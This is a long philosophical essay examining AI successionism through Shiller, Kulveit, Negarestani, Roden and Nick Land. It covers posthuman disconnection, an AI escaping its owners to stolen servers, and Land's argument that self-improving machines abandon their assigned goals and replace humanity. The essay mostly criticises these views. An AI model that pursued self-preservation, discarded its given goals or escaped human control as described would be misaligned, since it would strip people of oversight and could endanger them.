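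Several readers sided with the Forest Successionist. One pointed out that today's American forests are hardly untouched. Loggers have cut 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, less than 1 per cent of the original forest survives in the East, and an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. He said he would be delighted to see an engineered forest with trees the size of redwoods, handholds for climbing, peaches, walnuts, glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. Nothing like it occurs in nature, and he would happily replace many poor forests with it.

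Shiller's reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that every forest should stay exactly as it is. But his superforest contains living trees, and forest lovers could recognise it as an improvement by their existing standards. He also says he would not want to replace all the forests on Earth with it, because variety has value. A closer parallel to the superforest would be healthier and kinder humans, an option he considers but sets aside as inefficient. People also have wishes about their own future, which forests do not.

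The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general account of what the walker might be defending. Cohen thought that we value particular things as well as the value they contain. If an old college could be knocked down and replaced with a slightly better one, its members would have a reason to refuse, because they cherish *this* college. People who would always accept a better replacement care only about the value that things contain. Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify the loss, so his view doesn't refute Shiller's argument if artificial lives would be vastly better. But it does answer Shiller's question about what there could be in us that designers cannot replace. Shiller finds only one obvious candidate, naturalness. Cohen would say that an existing valuable thing is irreplaceable because a replacement is a different thing.

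One of the readers also thought that L Rudolf L's remedy defeats itself. L Rudolf L says that people may defend their part of the universe and have goals without justifying them in objective language. But the founders of AI companies and the machines can say the same. If nobody has to justify their goals, whoever is strongest will control the future, and before long that will not be humans. L Rudolf L needs a limit on what people may do to pursue their goals, such as a rule against taking what belongs to others. The reader replied that humans might gradually lose their influence without anyone breaking such a rule. That may be true, but it is an argument for better rules and doesn't show that losing influence would be good.

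The same reader imagined a woman fifty years from now who knows a compassionate, poetic and wise AI and would rather leave the future to it than have children. He asked why people who expect to agree with her one day shouldn't agree now. The answer depends on why they would change their minds. Someone who expects a drug to make him love the drug has no reason to love it already. If people expect to discover good reasons for her view, they should take that possibility seriously today, but they still have to wait for the reasons before acting on them.

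### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In 2025 Kulveit explained the spread of successionism without first asking whether it is true. He treats ideas as competing for human attention, and thinks some spread because they relieve a mental conflict. People who develop AI have an unusually painful one. They want to see themselves as heroes, but they spend their working days making machines more powerful, and most of them know the argument that machines much more powerful than we are might not leave us in control.

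Other pressures make this conflict worse. The thought that human skill and creativity may soon seem unimportant is sad, and the thought that everyone might die is frightening. Nobody wants to be on the losing side of history. The last few centuries have also taught people that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the thought that this technology could be fatal. The belief that AI will be humanity's worthy replacement relieves all of these pressures by letting builders see themselves as heroes again, the loss as progress, and the outcome they feared as the goal.

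Kulveit thinks people assemble the belief from existing ideas. Some are low opinions of humanity, based for example on its wars and its treatment of nature. Others raise the moral standing of machines or present succession as inevitable, as Sutton does. Chatbots may now spread such ideas too, since a character that claims to be conscious can attract devoted users. L Rudolf L thinks education also contributes. Gifted mathematics students discover a world that is cleaner and more beautiful than the one around them, and some come to feel that whatever is best must be abstract and unrelated to human bodies.

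If these explanations are right, they matter well beyond San Francisco. In an interview summarised by Qureshi, the interviewee points out that very few people have the technical skill to build frontier AI, so their private beliefs may affect decisions for the whole of civilisation. The interviewee also says that caution carries a social penalty in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" has become the lowest-status label and a company can gain prestige by announcing that it will replace all human labour.

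None of this refutes successionism. A surgeon who is paid per operation has a motive to believe that her patient needs one, but the patient may need one anyway, and the way to find out is to look at the scan. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe may have such motives too. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that they enjoy the belief because it makes them feel they hold a secret of enormous importance. One of Kulveit's readers wondered whether expecting doom might also be comfortable, because someone already sure of the worst can't be disappointed and can hardly be blamed for failing.

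An explanation of this kind can still weaken one sort of evidence, because if AI researchers would find the belief comforting whether or not it was true, the number who hold it is little reason to accept it. Kulveit goes further and says that close to zero philosophers endorse these views, and that competent ones see clear mistakes in the arguments. But Shiller is a philosopher, published his defence in an academic journal years before the current boom, and lists the places where it might fail. Kulveit's account may well explain why an engineer finds Shiller's conclusion a relief, but to show that the conclusion is false, he has to say which premise is wrong. He makes a start in a list of counter-arguments. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants to replace humanity will probably have to force or trick them. If that is true, Shiller's sixth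 premise fails, because the living would lose a great deal, and Shiller's own ban on force would rule out replacing them by force.

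## Whether posthuman minds would share human reason

Anyone who wants to hand the future to a better successor must be able to tell that it is better. Shiller compares the successor's life with ours, and Faggella asks whether we would gladly prefer it, so both assume that people could understand the successor well enough to judge. Vinge had doubted that anyone could foresee what would follow the arrival of such minds. Two philosophers have since disagreed about whether these minds would share human reason. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks anything that deserves to be called a mind would reason, and that reasoning would connect it to us however strange its body was. David Roden, of the Open University in Britain, thinks nothing we know guarantees such a connection.

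### Giving and asking for reasons

Negarestani builds on two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who explain thinking as something people do together. An owner might train a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. A child who says "that's red" may be no more accurate, but unlike the parrot, she has committed herself to the thing's being coloured and not green. If a friend points out that the light is odd, she has to defend her claim or give it up. Brandom, following Sellars, calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons.

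On this account, a sentence gets its meaning from the moves it allows. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, gives the example of a woman who sees a masked figure in red climbing a skyscraper. She has a right to say that Spiderman is climbing it, but not yet that Peter Parker is, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. A friend who does know can draw that conclusion from her report. Speakers keep score of what each has claimed and has a right to claim. Brandom thinks that a belief is a position in this scorekeeping, not a sentence stored in someone's head.

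The rules of the game are norms, and people can break them. A falling stone cannot disobey gravity, but a speaker can contradict herself, notice it and take something back. Brandom calls a creature "sentient" if it only responds reliably to its surroundings, and "sapient" if it can also answer for what it says and does. (Most other writers use "sentient" for a creature that can feel.)

Another American philosopher, Donald Davidson, argued that a creature without language has no beliefs. In his view, to believe something is to hold it true, which requires understanding that one could be mistaken. That requires the concept of belief, which he thought only speakers of a shared language could have. We say that a dog knows its master is home, but if the master is also the president of the bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson saw no way to settle the question,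 or even to make sense of it.

### Negarestani's inhumanism

Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, takes this ability to answer for oneself as what matters about being human. He completes the argument in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014). It goes roughly like this:

1. What sets humans apart, in the sense that matters, is that they can bind themselves by reasons. Membership of the species is only a biological fact.
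2. Anyone who commits herself to something also commits herself to what follows from it, including consequences she did not foresee.
3. Only reasoning can correct reasoning, so no tradition or instinct can exempt a belief about human beings from criticism.
4. Someone committed to humanity must therefore be ready to revise her picture of what humans are.
5. Reasoning is a practice, and people build it out of simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning. A machine could have those abilities too.
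6. Commitment to humanity is therefore commitment to a practice that may change beyond recognition and continue in bodies that are not human.

Negarestani calls this position inhumanism and regards it as humanism carried to its conclusion. He borrows an image from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote of man vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. In Negarestani's version, each wave of revision erases one portrait of man and makes room for a subtler one, until "human" may no longer be a useful name for what is left.

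The argument shows less than this image suggests. A belief can be open to revision without ever needing it. Physicists would give up the conservation of energy if the evidence required it, but they have held it for more than a century and a half. The belief that parents should love their children could likewise survive every criticism anyone can think of. The last step also leaves open who should carry on the practice, because machines' being able to reason would not give humans a reason to stop.

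In *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), Negarestani criticises both humanists who credit people with a fixed essence and antihumanists who want to demolish it. He mentions there that he now has objections to the piece, but he hasn't abandoned its main idea. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic against Nick Land, he describes the inhuman as a power of revision inside the human, "neither a hymn to the nonhuman nor a romance of the posthuman". His view is humanist because it requires something human to continue, but it comes close to posthumanism because that something is a practice that need not belong to human beings.

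Many humanists will object that there is more to being human than giving reasons. A newborn gives no reasons, and a man with advanced dementia may have stopped giving them, but their families don't doubt that they are human. Machines that argued impeccably but cared only about number theory might also seem poor heirs to people who loved music and their friends. Negarestani can reply that reasoners have to defend their goals as well as their beliefs, so the machines would at least have to ask whether number theory deserved all their attention. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser never asks such a question, because he gives it only the skill to reach its goals. It is much less certain that asking would lead the machines back to anything like friendship, since they might find good arguments for what they already wanted.

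### Teaching a machine to talk

Negarestani's 2018 book *Intelligence and Spirit* develops the claim that reasoning could move into other bodies. According to Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), its main influence besides Sellars and Brandom is Hegel. The "spirit" of the title is Hegel's *Geist*, a German word that also means mind. Urbanomic's *Reengineering Philosophy* describes two ideas that Negarestani takes from Hegel: that mind is defined by what it does, and that it belongs to a community with a shared language, never to one individual alone.

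In the central chapters, Negarestani asks what a simple automaton with sensors would need before we would recognise it as intelligent. According to a review in Triple Ampersand (2019), he nicknames the automaton Kanzi and gives it adult guardians, who teach it language. He also considers how it could order things in space and time, form representations and become aware of itself. Kanzi is a thought experiment, so nobody has shown that an automaton would become intelligent this way. But it explains why Negarestani expects reason to link humans and posthuman minds. A machine that became a mind by talking with people would share at least one language with them.

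Even if the first posthuman minds shared human reason, their descendants might not. Most English speakers need a translation to read *Beowulf*, which is about a thousand years old, and machines as fast as Hanson's ems could change as much in a year. Scholars can still translate *Beowulf*, partly because every generation since has talked with the one before and left records. Later machines could remain intelligible in the same way if somebody at each stage could still talk with those before and after, but this wouldn't help with minds that had never needed language.

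### The wide human

Roden thinks such minds are possible. His view, which he calls speculative posthumanism, is the single claim that technology could give humans descendants who are no longer human. Unlike transhumanists, who recommend enhancement, he makes no recommendation at this stage.

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) distinguishes two senses of "human" to say when a descendant stops being human. The narrow human is the biological species. The Wide Human is the whole system of people and the things they live with, such as languages, cities, farm animals and phones. People and these things depend on each other. A financial market would stop without people, and people could not do long division without being taught numerals. Anything that depends on this system to keep going and contributes to it is widely human, including a toothbrush or a pet pig.

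A wide descendant is anything that a technical process produces from part of the Wide Human or from an earlier wide descendant, such as a genetically altered child, an upload or a program. It is posthuman if and only if technical alteration has taken it, or a being it descends from, out of the Wide Human. Roden calls this departure disconnection and compares posthumans to animals that have gone feral. He later adds that only agents can disconnect, because otherwise discarded phones would be posthuman.

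Disconnection is therefore different from being strange or being superior:

| | Mind unlike ours | Abilities beyond ours | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman still vigorous at 170 | No | Yes | No |
| Superintelligent adviser that people power and repair | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Uploads that supply all their own needs on an asteroid | No | No | Yes |
| Simple robots that mine, repair and copy themselves in the wild | Yes | No | Yes |

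Bostrom would call the woman posthuman because of her long healthy life, but by Roden's definition she isn't, since she still needs pharmacies and farms. Roden avoids the word "enhancement" because a being might disconnect by losing abilities. The Borg in *Star Trek*, for example, gain great collective power by suppressing each member's judgement. Roden thinks beings less capable than us would be unlikely to manage on their own, though he doesn't rule it out.

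He pointed out in 2013 that no existing AI came close to disconnecting, since people had to build it, maintain it and supply its power. Even a program that escaped from its owners and hid on stolen servers would need people to run the power stations.

*The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, questions why beings that disconnect from the human system should turn out stranger than those that stay inside it. Uploads on an asteroid, for example, might go on telling the same jokes for centuries. Roden can accept this, since his definition of posthumans doesn't specify what their minds are like. But he then needs a separate argument to show that those minds would be hard to understand.

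### Whether anything guarantees understanding

As Roden describes them, his opponents argue that humans know they are agents and can reflect on their own case to discover the conditions that every agent meets. Posthumans would also be agents, so on this view we already know that they would meet those conditions. If one of the conditions is the ability to give and ask for reasons, posthumans would be people we could talk to, whatever their bodies were like.

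In *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), Roden doubts that reflection can reveal so much. For instance, time seems to flow smoothly, but people cannot tell by introspection whether the flow is smooth at the finest scale, just as they cannot remember very small differences in colour. Some philosophers have nevertheless taken this flow to be a condition of experiencing any world. Roden calls such features of experience "dark", because having them teaches us little about them. If people know their own minds this poorly, they have little basis for saying what every mind must be like.

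Brandom starts from public behaviour instead of private experience, but Roden thinks his account has a problem with rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who had only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in her past behaviour settles which rule she was following. Brandom agrees, and concludes that a norm must be more than a regular pattern of behaviour. He says norms exist because people treat one another's actions as right or wrong. In his simplest example, a ticket-taker gives ticket holders the right to enter by letting them in.

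Critics including Daniel Dennett and Anandi Hattiangadi reply that this behaviour is ambiguous too. It fits the rule that ticket holders may enter, but it also fits a rule admitting only ticket holders born within five miles, if everyone with a ticket today was born that close. It even fits a rule admitting nobody, if the ticket-taker keeps breaking it by mistake. If his own thoughts settle which rule he is applying, he already has a mind, and Brandom was trying to explain how creatures without minds came to have them. If an onlooker settles it by interpreting him, someone has to explain how the onlooker can do so. Roden concludes that anyone who explains minds by shared norms relies on an interpreter whose abilities nobody has described. Without that description, we cannot say which minds the interpreter would be unable to interpret.

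*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that Brandom's later work on Hegel can be read as a reply. In that work, Brandom compares norms to the common law, in which judges make a rule more definite by finding a principle in past cases. This explains well how rules become more precise, but it doesn't seem to explain how the first norms arose, because judges can already think.

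Still, Roden has shown only that we can't prove from our own case that every possible mind needs norms. It may be true anyway, and Roden accepts this, since he wants to leave the question to experience. The lack of a proof is a poor reason to expect minds without norms, just as the lack of a full explanation of how life began is a poor reason to expect living things that contain no chemicals. Roden's criticism of Negarestani is stronger if inhumanism is a theory of every serious intelligence, as Roden takes it to be. If Negarestani claims only that reasoners are humanity's proper heirs, the claim can be true even if the universe is full of minds that never reason.

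### Minds that might defeat us

In one of Roden's examples, people link their brains so closely that they share images and models directly and stop using sentences. After some generations, they can no longer form a belief that anyone could state, such as that Lima is in Peru. Neither they nor we can take part in the other's society, and the two groups drift apart like newly separated species.

Roden's most extreme case is an agent he calls hyperplastic, which can change any detail of its own structure without losing the power to do so again. He assumes that beliefs and desires depend on the physical state of a body, but that nobody could deduce them from a description of that state. A hyperplastic agent therefore can't work out in advance what it will believe or want after it rewires itself. Roden infers that it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire. People understand one another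 through those ideas, so they could not understand such an agent.

Roden's argument about hyperplastic agents is too hasty. A woman can't deduce her mood from the chemistry of coffee, but she has learned from experience that coffee makes her alert. A hyperplastic agent could similarly record how changes to its structure affect it, although these records would help less if it kept trying structures that nobody had tried before. Outsiders might also find it useful to describe the agent as having desires, even if the agent did not. Roden admits that full hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and he offers the idea as a warning against parochial views of minds, not as a proof.

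In 2013 he argued that understanding posthumans is not guaranteed, but that we have no grounds for calling it impossible in principle. Disconnection might be gradual, and some of the linked people might keep enough language to interpret for the rest. The technology that made posthumans might also let us create such interpreters. That is a real hope, but only people who had already become partly posthuman might then understand them.

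### The silent flood controller

Suppose a system runs the dams on a river and has forecast every flood correctly for fifty years. One day, in dry weather, it opens a gate and floods a farmer's field, destroying her crop. A storm arrives a week later, and engineers find that the empty reservoir has saved a city. The farmer asks why the system chose her field and not her neighbour's. It cannot answer, because it contains nothing like a sentence.

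By Negarestani's standard, the controller is a superb instrument. It responds to rain as reliably as anything could, but it acknowledges no rule and cannot admit a mistake, so it isn't a partner in reasoning. If it outlasted humanity and kept the river in order for a million years, nothing that he values in humanity would have survived in it. Now suppose a later model could argue with the farmer, and would flood a different field when she had the better case. It could become one of us, since he holds that reasoners can extend the boundaries of their "we". (Today's language models raise the opposite doubt. They supply reasons on request, but may not be bound by them.)

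Roden would call the controller widely human, like a toothbrush, as long as it depends on crews to replace its turbines. He would call it posthuman if it began to mine its own metal, build its own parts and pursue purposes that no human had set. Its silence would not show that it lacked a mind, or that its existence had no value of its own.

A system that gives no reasons can still be interpretable. Engineers might predict the controller's behavior very well by saying that it believes a storm is coming and wants to protect the city. On Dennett's account, being predictable in this way is enough to have beliefs. Brandom replies that the controller has these beliefs only because the engineers attribute them to it, just as a fly-catching frog has beliefs only because we attribute them to it.

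None of this would satisfy the farmer, who has lost a year's income and wants someone to answer to her. A good prediction of the controller's next move doesn't give her that. Negarestani has the stronger case here, because only something that takes part in giving reasons can be accountable to her. But his account is less useful to the engineer who has to decide whether switching the controller off would harm it. Roden is right that a being can matter without being able to argue. Octopuses, for example, give no reasons, but there is good evidence that they feel pain.

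### Whether a mind nobody could read is a mind

A follower of Davidson might object that Roden's strangest examples are not minds at all. We credit people with beliefs because the beliefs make sense of what they say and do. If no interpreter could ever make sense of anything a thing does, it is unclear what calling it a mind adds. Anyone who allows such minds also has trouble explaining why a boulder isn't a mind with thoughts that nobody will ever detect.

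Roden stages this as a dispute between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla argues that there could be agents we would never recognise, so the concept of an agent must cover more than our tests can detect. Charybdis finds it absurd that a concept could apply where nobody could apply it. Roden answers that Charybdis can then say only that agents are whatever people, given their habits, call agents. That definition doesn't help with a future in which people and their habits may have disappeared.

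He can also ask who is supposed to do the interpreting. No modern scholar could read Egyptian hieroglyphs before the 1820s, but the people who carved them plainly had minds. Davidson's follower will say that a good enough interpreter could have read them all along, but he then has to say how good that interpreter must be. Requiring only human ability would be parochial, and nobody knows what an ideal reader could make sense of.

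Roden rules out boulders as agents by tying agency to what he calls functional autonomy, the ability to use the world to keep oneself going, which boulders lack. A hurricane is harder to rule out because it draws energy from warm water and keeps its shape for days, though Roden could say that it has only a little functional autonomy. He then withdraws much of this account by allowing that a hyperplastic agent might have no fixed form or condition to maintain, and so might not keep itself going in any sense we know. He also accepts that his thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened.

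That unnecessary concession weakens his theory a great deal, because a theory of posthumans that can't identify one is hard to use. If astronomers saw a swarm of machines taking Mercury apart and building engines from the pieces, they would know that something was acting long before they knew why. There could be agents that we recognise by what they do but whose thoughts we could never understand. That possibility is enough to refute the view that reason must connect us to whatever comes next.

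### Deciding before anyone can judge

The possibility of such agents creates a dilemma that Roden calls the posthuman impasse. If posthumans emerge, they will emerge from our technology, so we share responsibility for them and ought to assess what we are doing. But we may be unable to assess their lives before any exist. Considering only technology's effects on humans would be irresponsible when so much might be at stake.

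Roden illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which trading programs run an economy too fast for anyone with a continuous conscious self to take part, and grind up inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can decide that this is dreadful within his own story, but Roden warns that people who met real posthumans could not assume that a world without humans was worse than one without posthumans.

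He thinks there is a way out, and argues for it roughly like this:

1. We have an interest in assessing the posthumans that our technology might produce.
2. What they are like will emerge only from the process that makes them, so nobody can work it out beforehand.
3. Once some exist, people may be able to study them, especially people who have changed in the same direction.
4. We therefore have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman ourselves.

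The obvious objection is that this offers no guidance, since people would have to act first and judge later. It also misdescribes the duty to assess. A doctor considering an untested drug for a patient ought to find out what it does, but that duty is no reason to prescribe it, because if she doesn't, there is nothing to assess. Likewise, people who don't create posthumans have no posthuman lives to answer for.

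Roden's best reply is that nobody knows how to avoid the research that leads to disconnection. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege worked on formal logic, which seemed remote from practical life. Engineers later based the syntax of programming languages on work like theirs, and no nineteenth-century forecaster could have predicted the effect on the world. We may already be doing the research that leads to disconnection without being able to identify it.

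Roden uses the same point against a strict precautionary principle. A rule that banned every technology with uncertain long-term effects would ban nearly all of them. It would also ban abandoning a technology that billions of people depend on, since that is risky too. A more reasonable rule would require some evidence of harm before restricting a technology. But that evidence will appear only when a disconnection is already close, so Roden thinks sensible caution allows people to continue until they can see it.

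A reviewer of Roden's *Posthuman Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* draws from the book the uncomfortable thought that we might not notice the transition to the posthuman until it was over. The reviewer also points out that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents, perhaps because they lacked the emotions that move people to act well. People also couldn't test a posthuman safely in a laboratory first. A being that they kept there and supplied with power would still belong to what Roden calls the Wide Human, so by his definition it wouldn't be posthuman yet.

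People who changed themselves to evaluate the result from the inside would be unreliable judges, since their approval, like that of Bostrom's tireless workers, might only be a result of the change. By 2018, Roden had recognized a related problem. Some group has to make any decision about becoming posthuman, but part of what it would be deciding is who belongs in the group.

Roden's scepticism about the value of posthuman lives still leaves us able to judge harms to humans. We may be unable to say whether life as a trading program is worth living, but we understand what losing their planet would mean for people. We don't need a theory of posthuman happiness to justify a rule against building things that might kill everyone. Roden agrees that some disconnections could be terrible for humans, though his arguments make that danger harder to predict.

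Negarestani's account suggests a further rule, though he doesn't propose it himself. People could require each generation of machines to be able to explain its decisions to the previous one, and to some humans, before it takes on any power that they can't take back. Disconnection would then happen slowly, if at all, and there would be interpreters when it did. The rule might exclude some wonderful minds that have no use for explanations. It would also stop the silent flood controller from running the river alone, which the people in the city it saved might well oppose.

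## Intelligence that keeps nothing human

Negarestani hopes that reason will outlast the human species. The English philosopher Nick Land expects neither to last, and he seems to enjoy the prospect. In his account, capitalism has been turning into a machine intelligence for about five hundred years. People have done most of the work so far, but it will continue without them once machines can do it better.

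Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), he gave a talk there called "Meltdown" in the spring of 1994 to academics, artists and hackers. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right. His philosophy is known as "accelerationism", a name the cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined in 2010 for thinkers who wanted to make capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better". White-supremacist terrorists now use the word for a different doctrine, which calls for hastening society's collapse through violence.

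### Five centuries of runaway trade

Land, in *Meltdown*, mixes philosophy with slang from science-fiction novels, and much of the text is closer to a prose poem than to an essay. Without the slang, the argument has six steps:

1. In the Renaissance, better calculation and ocean navigation tied trade to technology. Trade paid for new techniques, and new techniques brought more trade.
2. Wages are a cost, so firms replace workers with machines wherever machines are cheaper.
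3. The owners aren't in charge either, because an investor who puts anything ahead of profit loses ground to one who doesn't.
4. Intelligence is profitable, so markets "learn to manufacture intelligence".
5. Governments try to regain control, but the process has already broken every empire that stood in its way, from Napoleon's to the Soviet Union.
6. People are useful to the process only while machines can't replace them. After that they are "a problem, drag".

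Land concludes that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He writes as if capital had wishes and describes AI as an invasion from the future, but his argument doesn't depend on either idea. It requires only that the process has a direction nobody chose and that nobody can reverse it.

There is some evidence of a trend away from personal judgement. *Make Yourself Human Again*, a 2023 Palladium essay that takes Land very seriously, describes a startup founder who had put algorithms in charge of important decisions because he thought people were corruptible. The essay points out that bookkeeping, bureaucracy and the rule of law also removed personal judgement from decisions, long before computers. But people can hand decisions to a procedure without giving up its purpose, and these inventions often served people very well. For example, a judge who must follow the law can't jail her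 private enemies.

"Meltdown" also contains a timetable of ten thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half as long as the one before, down to one year. Like the doublings in Chalmers's speed explosion, the series runs out after a finite time, in 2012. Humanity survived that year, and real history doesn't fall into exact powers of two. Land evidently picked the dates to fit the curve, so the list isn't evidence for it, though readers can still enjoy it as science fiction.

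Palladium admits that events have moved more slowly than Land seemed to expect, but thinks his basic forecast still stands. Spike Art Magazine suggests that the forecast has partly come true as a "boring dystopia", in which technology and markets erode people's intellects and their protection at work. This is a much weaker claim than Land's, because humans are still present in that future.

### Thermostats and howling loudspeakers

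In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land restated the theory using two kinds of feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback. It turns the heating off when the room gets too warm and on when the room cools, so the temperature stays about the same. Positive feedback makes a change grow. A microphone too near its loudspeaker picks up the sound, the speaker plays it back louder, and within a second or so the speaker is howling.

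Land thinks commerce and industry amplify each other in a feedback loop, which people keep trying to restrain through regulation. The loop has no purpose outside itself: "It grows in order to grow. Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He takes the idea partly from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked in 1972 whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or "accelerate the process". Karl Marx had said something similar in 1848, when he supported free trade because it would bring the revolution sooner. Land keeps the idea of acceleration but doesn't expect it to lead to a workers' revolution. He thinks capitalism is already a more thorough revolution than any that people could organise against it.

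But positive feedback doesn't always grow without limit. The howl of audio feedback gets only as loud as the amplifier can make it, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. Land needs a further reason to think that nothing will limit this circuit before it has replaced everyone.

He offers one when he argues that acceleration shrinks the time people have to think and respond, so a public debate about it begins "just in time to be too late". This is a real difficulty for parliaments, but people can decide in advance on brakes that work at machine speed. American stock exchanges automatically halt all trading when prices fall too far in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, without anyone having to hold a debate during the crash.

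Land also protects the theory with a definition. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism, which would speed up technology and get rid of capitalism. Land replies that this is impossible because anything that can keep acceleration going is capital "by essence". But governments paid for the Moon rockets and the early internet. If those projects also count as capital, the word covers any process that speeds up technology. Land would then have to show separately that each such process can't be steered, and the history of private markets alone couldn't show that.

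### The case against fixed goals

If the orthogonality thesis is right, and almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, people might build a superintelligence that cared about them for ever. Land denies this in a series of blog essays from the 2010s. Put together, they make the following case:

1. Almost any goal gives a mind reasons to preserve itself, gather resources, work efficiently and be inventive. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described these drives in 2008, and supporters of orthogonality accept them.
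2. Every final goal in nature began as a means that grew out of proportion.
3. There are therefore no real purposes except these drives.
4. The most important of them is improving one's own intelligence, because it helps with all the others. A mind won't do this unless it wants to, so a self-improving mind must value its own improvement.
5. Such a mind will examine its goals as well as its methods, and it won't remain loyal to a goal that somebody fixed in advance.
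6. A mind that improves itself without restriction will beat any mind that holds back for the sake of such a goal.
7. Intelligence that lasts will therefore pursue more intelligence as an end in itself.

People often object that this would doom humanity. Land answers, correctly, that a conclusion can be frightening and still be true. If the argument is wrong, the error must be in one of its steps.

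In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes Land's statement of the second step: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." A terminal value is a final goal, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. Pollack, a blogger critical of Land, finds the claim plausible. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, people now want love and novelty for their own sake, whatever first produced those wants. So the second step, if true, is evidence against the third. Nature has already produced intelligent creatures whose goals are left over from an earlier process, and a machine could have such goals too.

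Pollack adds that Land can't know whether purposes exist outside nature. If none do, Pollack thinks he is free to choose any goal, such as loving his neighbour.

The fourth step confuses wanting something with wanting it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser would improve itself only because a cleverer machine can make more paperclips, yet for a very long time it might behave exactly like Land's lover of intelligence. In a later version of the argument, Land calls superhuman intelligence Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi, and reasons that we need Pythia to get whatever we want, so Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani objects in Triple Ampersand on the same grounds, saying that he needs oxygen to write, but what he wants is to write.

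### Whether a better mind would change its mind

Land defends his fifth step by changing a well-known thought experiment. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, and this shows why a mind would protect its goals. In Land's version, the pill will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, and it may change his values in ways he can't work out until he has taken it. Land asks whether there is anything we trust more than intelligence to tell us what to do. If Gandhi refuses, he has to give a reason, and Land thinks anyone who reasons has already accepted the authority of thought.

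Gandhi has more than these two options. He could take a tenth of the pill and wait a year, look for a pill with better-understood effects, or ask friends to stop him if he became cruel. He could do any of these without refusing to think. A pill might also improve his chess while damaging his judgement about values, so he can trust good thinking without trusting every change that makes him more capable.

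But Land is right that thinking can disturb a goal. Imagine a machine ordered to keep the fluid of heat, which many eighteenth-century chemists believed in, from leaking out of a house. When the machine learns that heat is the motion of particles and that no such fluid exists, it has to decide what its instructions should mean now. It could insulate the house, or conclude that it has no job. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay that credits Land with inspiring many of its ideas, takes a position between his and Bostrom's, in which goals are neither independent of intelligence nor settled by it. This seems to fit the machine, which has to reconsider its goal once it understands heat but has learned nothing that would require it to give up houses and pursue intelligence.

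That leaves competition. Suppose two machines start with equal resources and could double them every year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1 per cent a year on paperclips and so grows by a factor of only 1.98. The difference compounds, as it did between Bostrom's competing uploads. Land can argue that in the long run the second machine must either lose or stop making paperclips, and that if it stops for ever, its official goal no longer matters to anyone.

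However, Land's conclusion requires close competition that never ends, and the machines may run out of matter before the full reinvestor can win. If they started from a kilogram each and could somehow go on doubling, they would use up all the ordinary matter in the observable universe in about 176 years. By then the full reinvestor would be about six times as large as the paperclip maker, which might be enough to win a war. But if the paperclip maker had started with ten times as much, it would still be ahead when the matter ran out. A machine with a good lead could keep making paperclips without falling behind, and two machines of similar strength might prefer a treaty to a war.

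Competition also rewards survival and growth rather than intelligence as such. Bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without a brain. A young sea squirt uses a simple brain to find a rock, then digests most of that brain after settling there. A machine that valued thinking for its own sake might spend its time on number theory while a less intelligent rival built weapons. Land's argument gives a good reason to worry, as Bostrom had, that goals will shift in a world of competing machines, but it doesn't show that they would all shift towards intelligence.

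### Lê on human vanity

The Melbourne philosopher Vincent Lê, who defended Land against Negarestani in 2019 and published a book about Land, *Unknown Lands*, in 2025, thinks a single motive explains Land's whole career. In Aeon's *The no-human future* (2026), Lê describes that motive as a critique of human narcissism. On this account, people picture reality in their own image and behave as if the universe revolved around them. Death refutes this, because everyone dies and eventually none of our values or ideals will survive.

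On this reading, Land hoped in about 1988 that an uprising against capitalism would break the human habit of seeing ourselves everywhere. He still wanted to break the habit in 1993, but by then he thought capitalism was doing so better than any rebel could. He expected a coming superintelligence to show that human intelligence was limited and accidental, one kind among others. Verso Books' *On Nick Land* resists readings that find a writer's last position already there at the start, and compares a writer's career to a walk through forking paths. Land could presumably have taken another path in 1993, which is a reason for caution about Lê's biography, though the philosophical motive may still be the best thing in Land's work.

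It is odd, then, that Land makes intelligence, which humans have long considered their finest quality, the point towards which five centuries of history lead. A philosopher who really thought that the universe had no favourites might expect it to end up with only bacteria, or with no life at all. Palladium compares Land to Teilhard de Chardin, who saw history drawing towards a union with God. Compact likewise calls accelerationism "far too optimistic" because it gives history a goal that vindicates everything before it.

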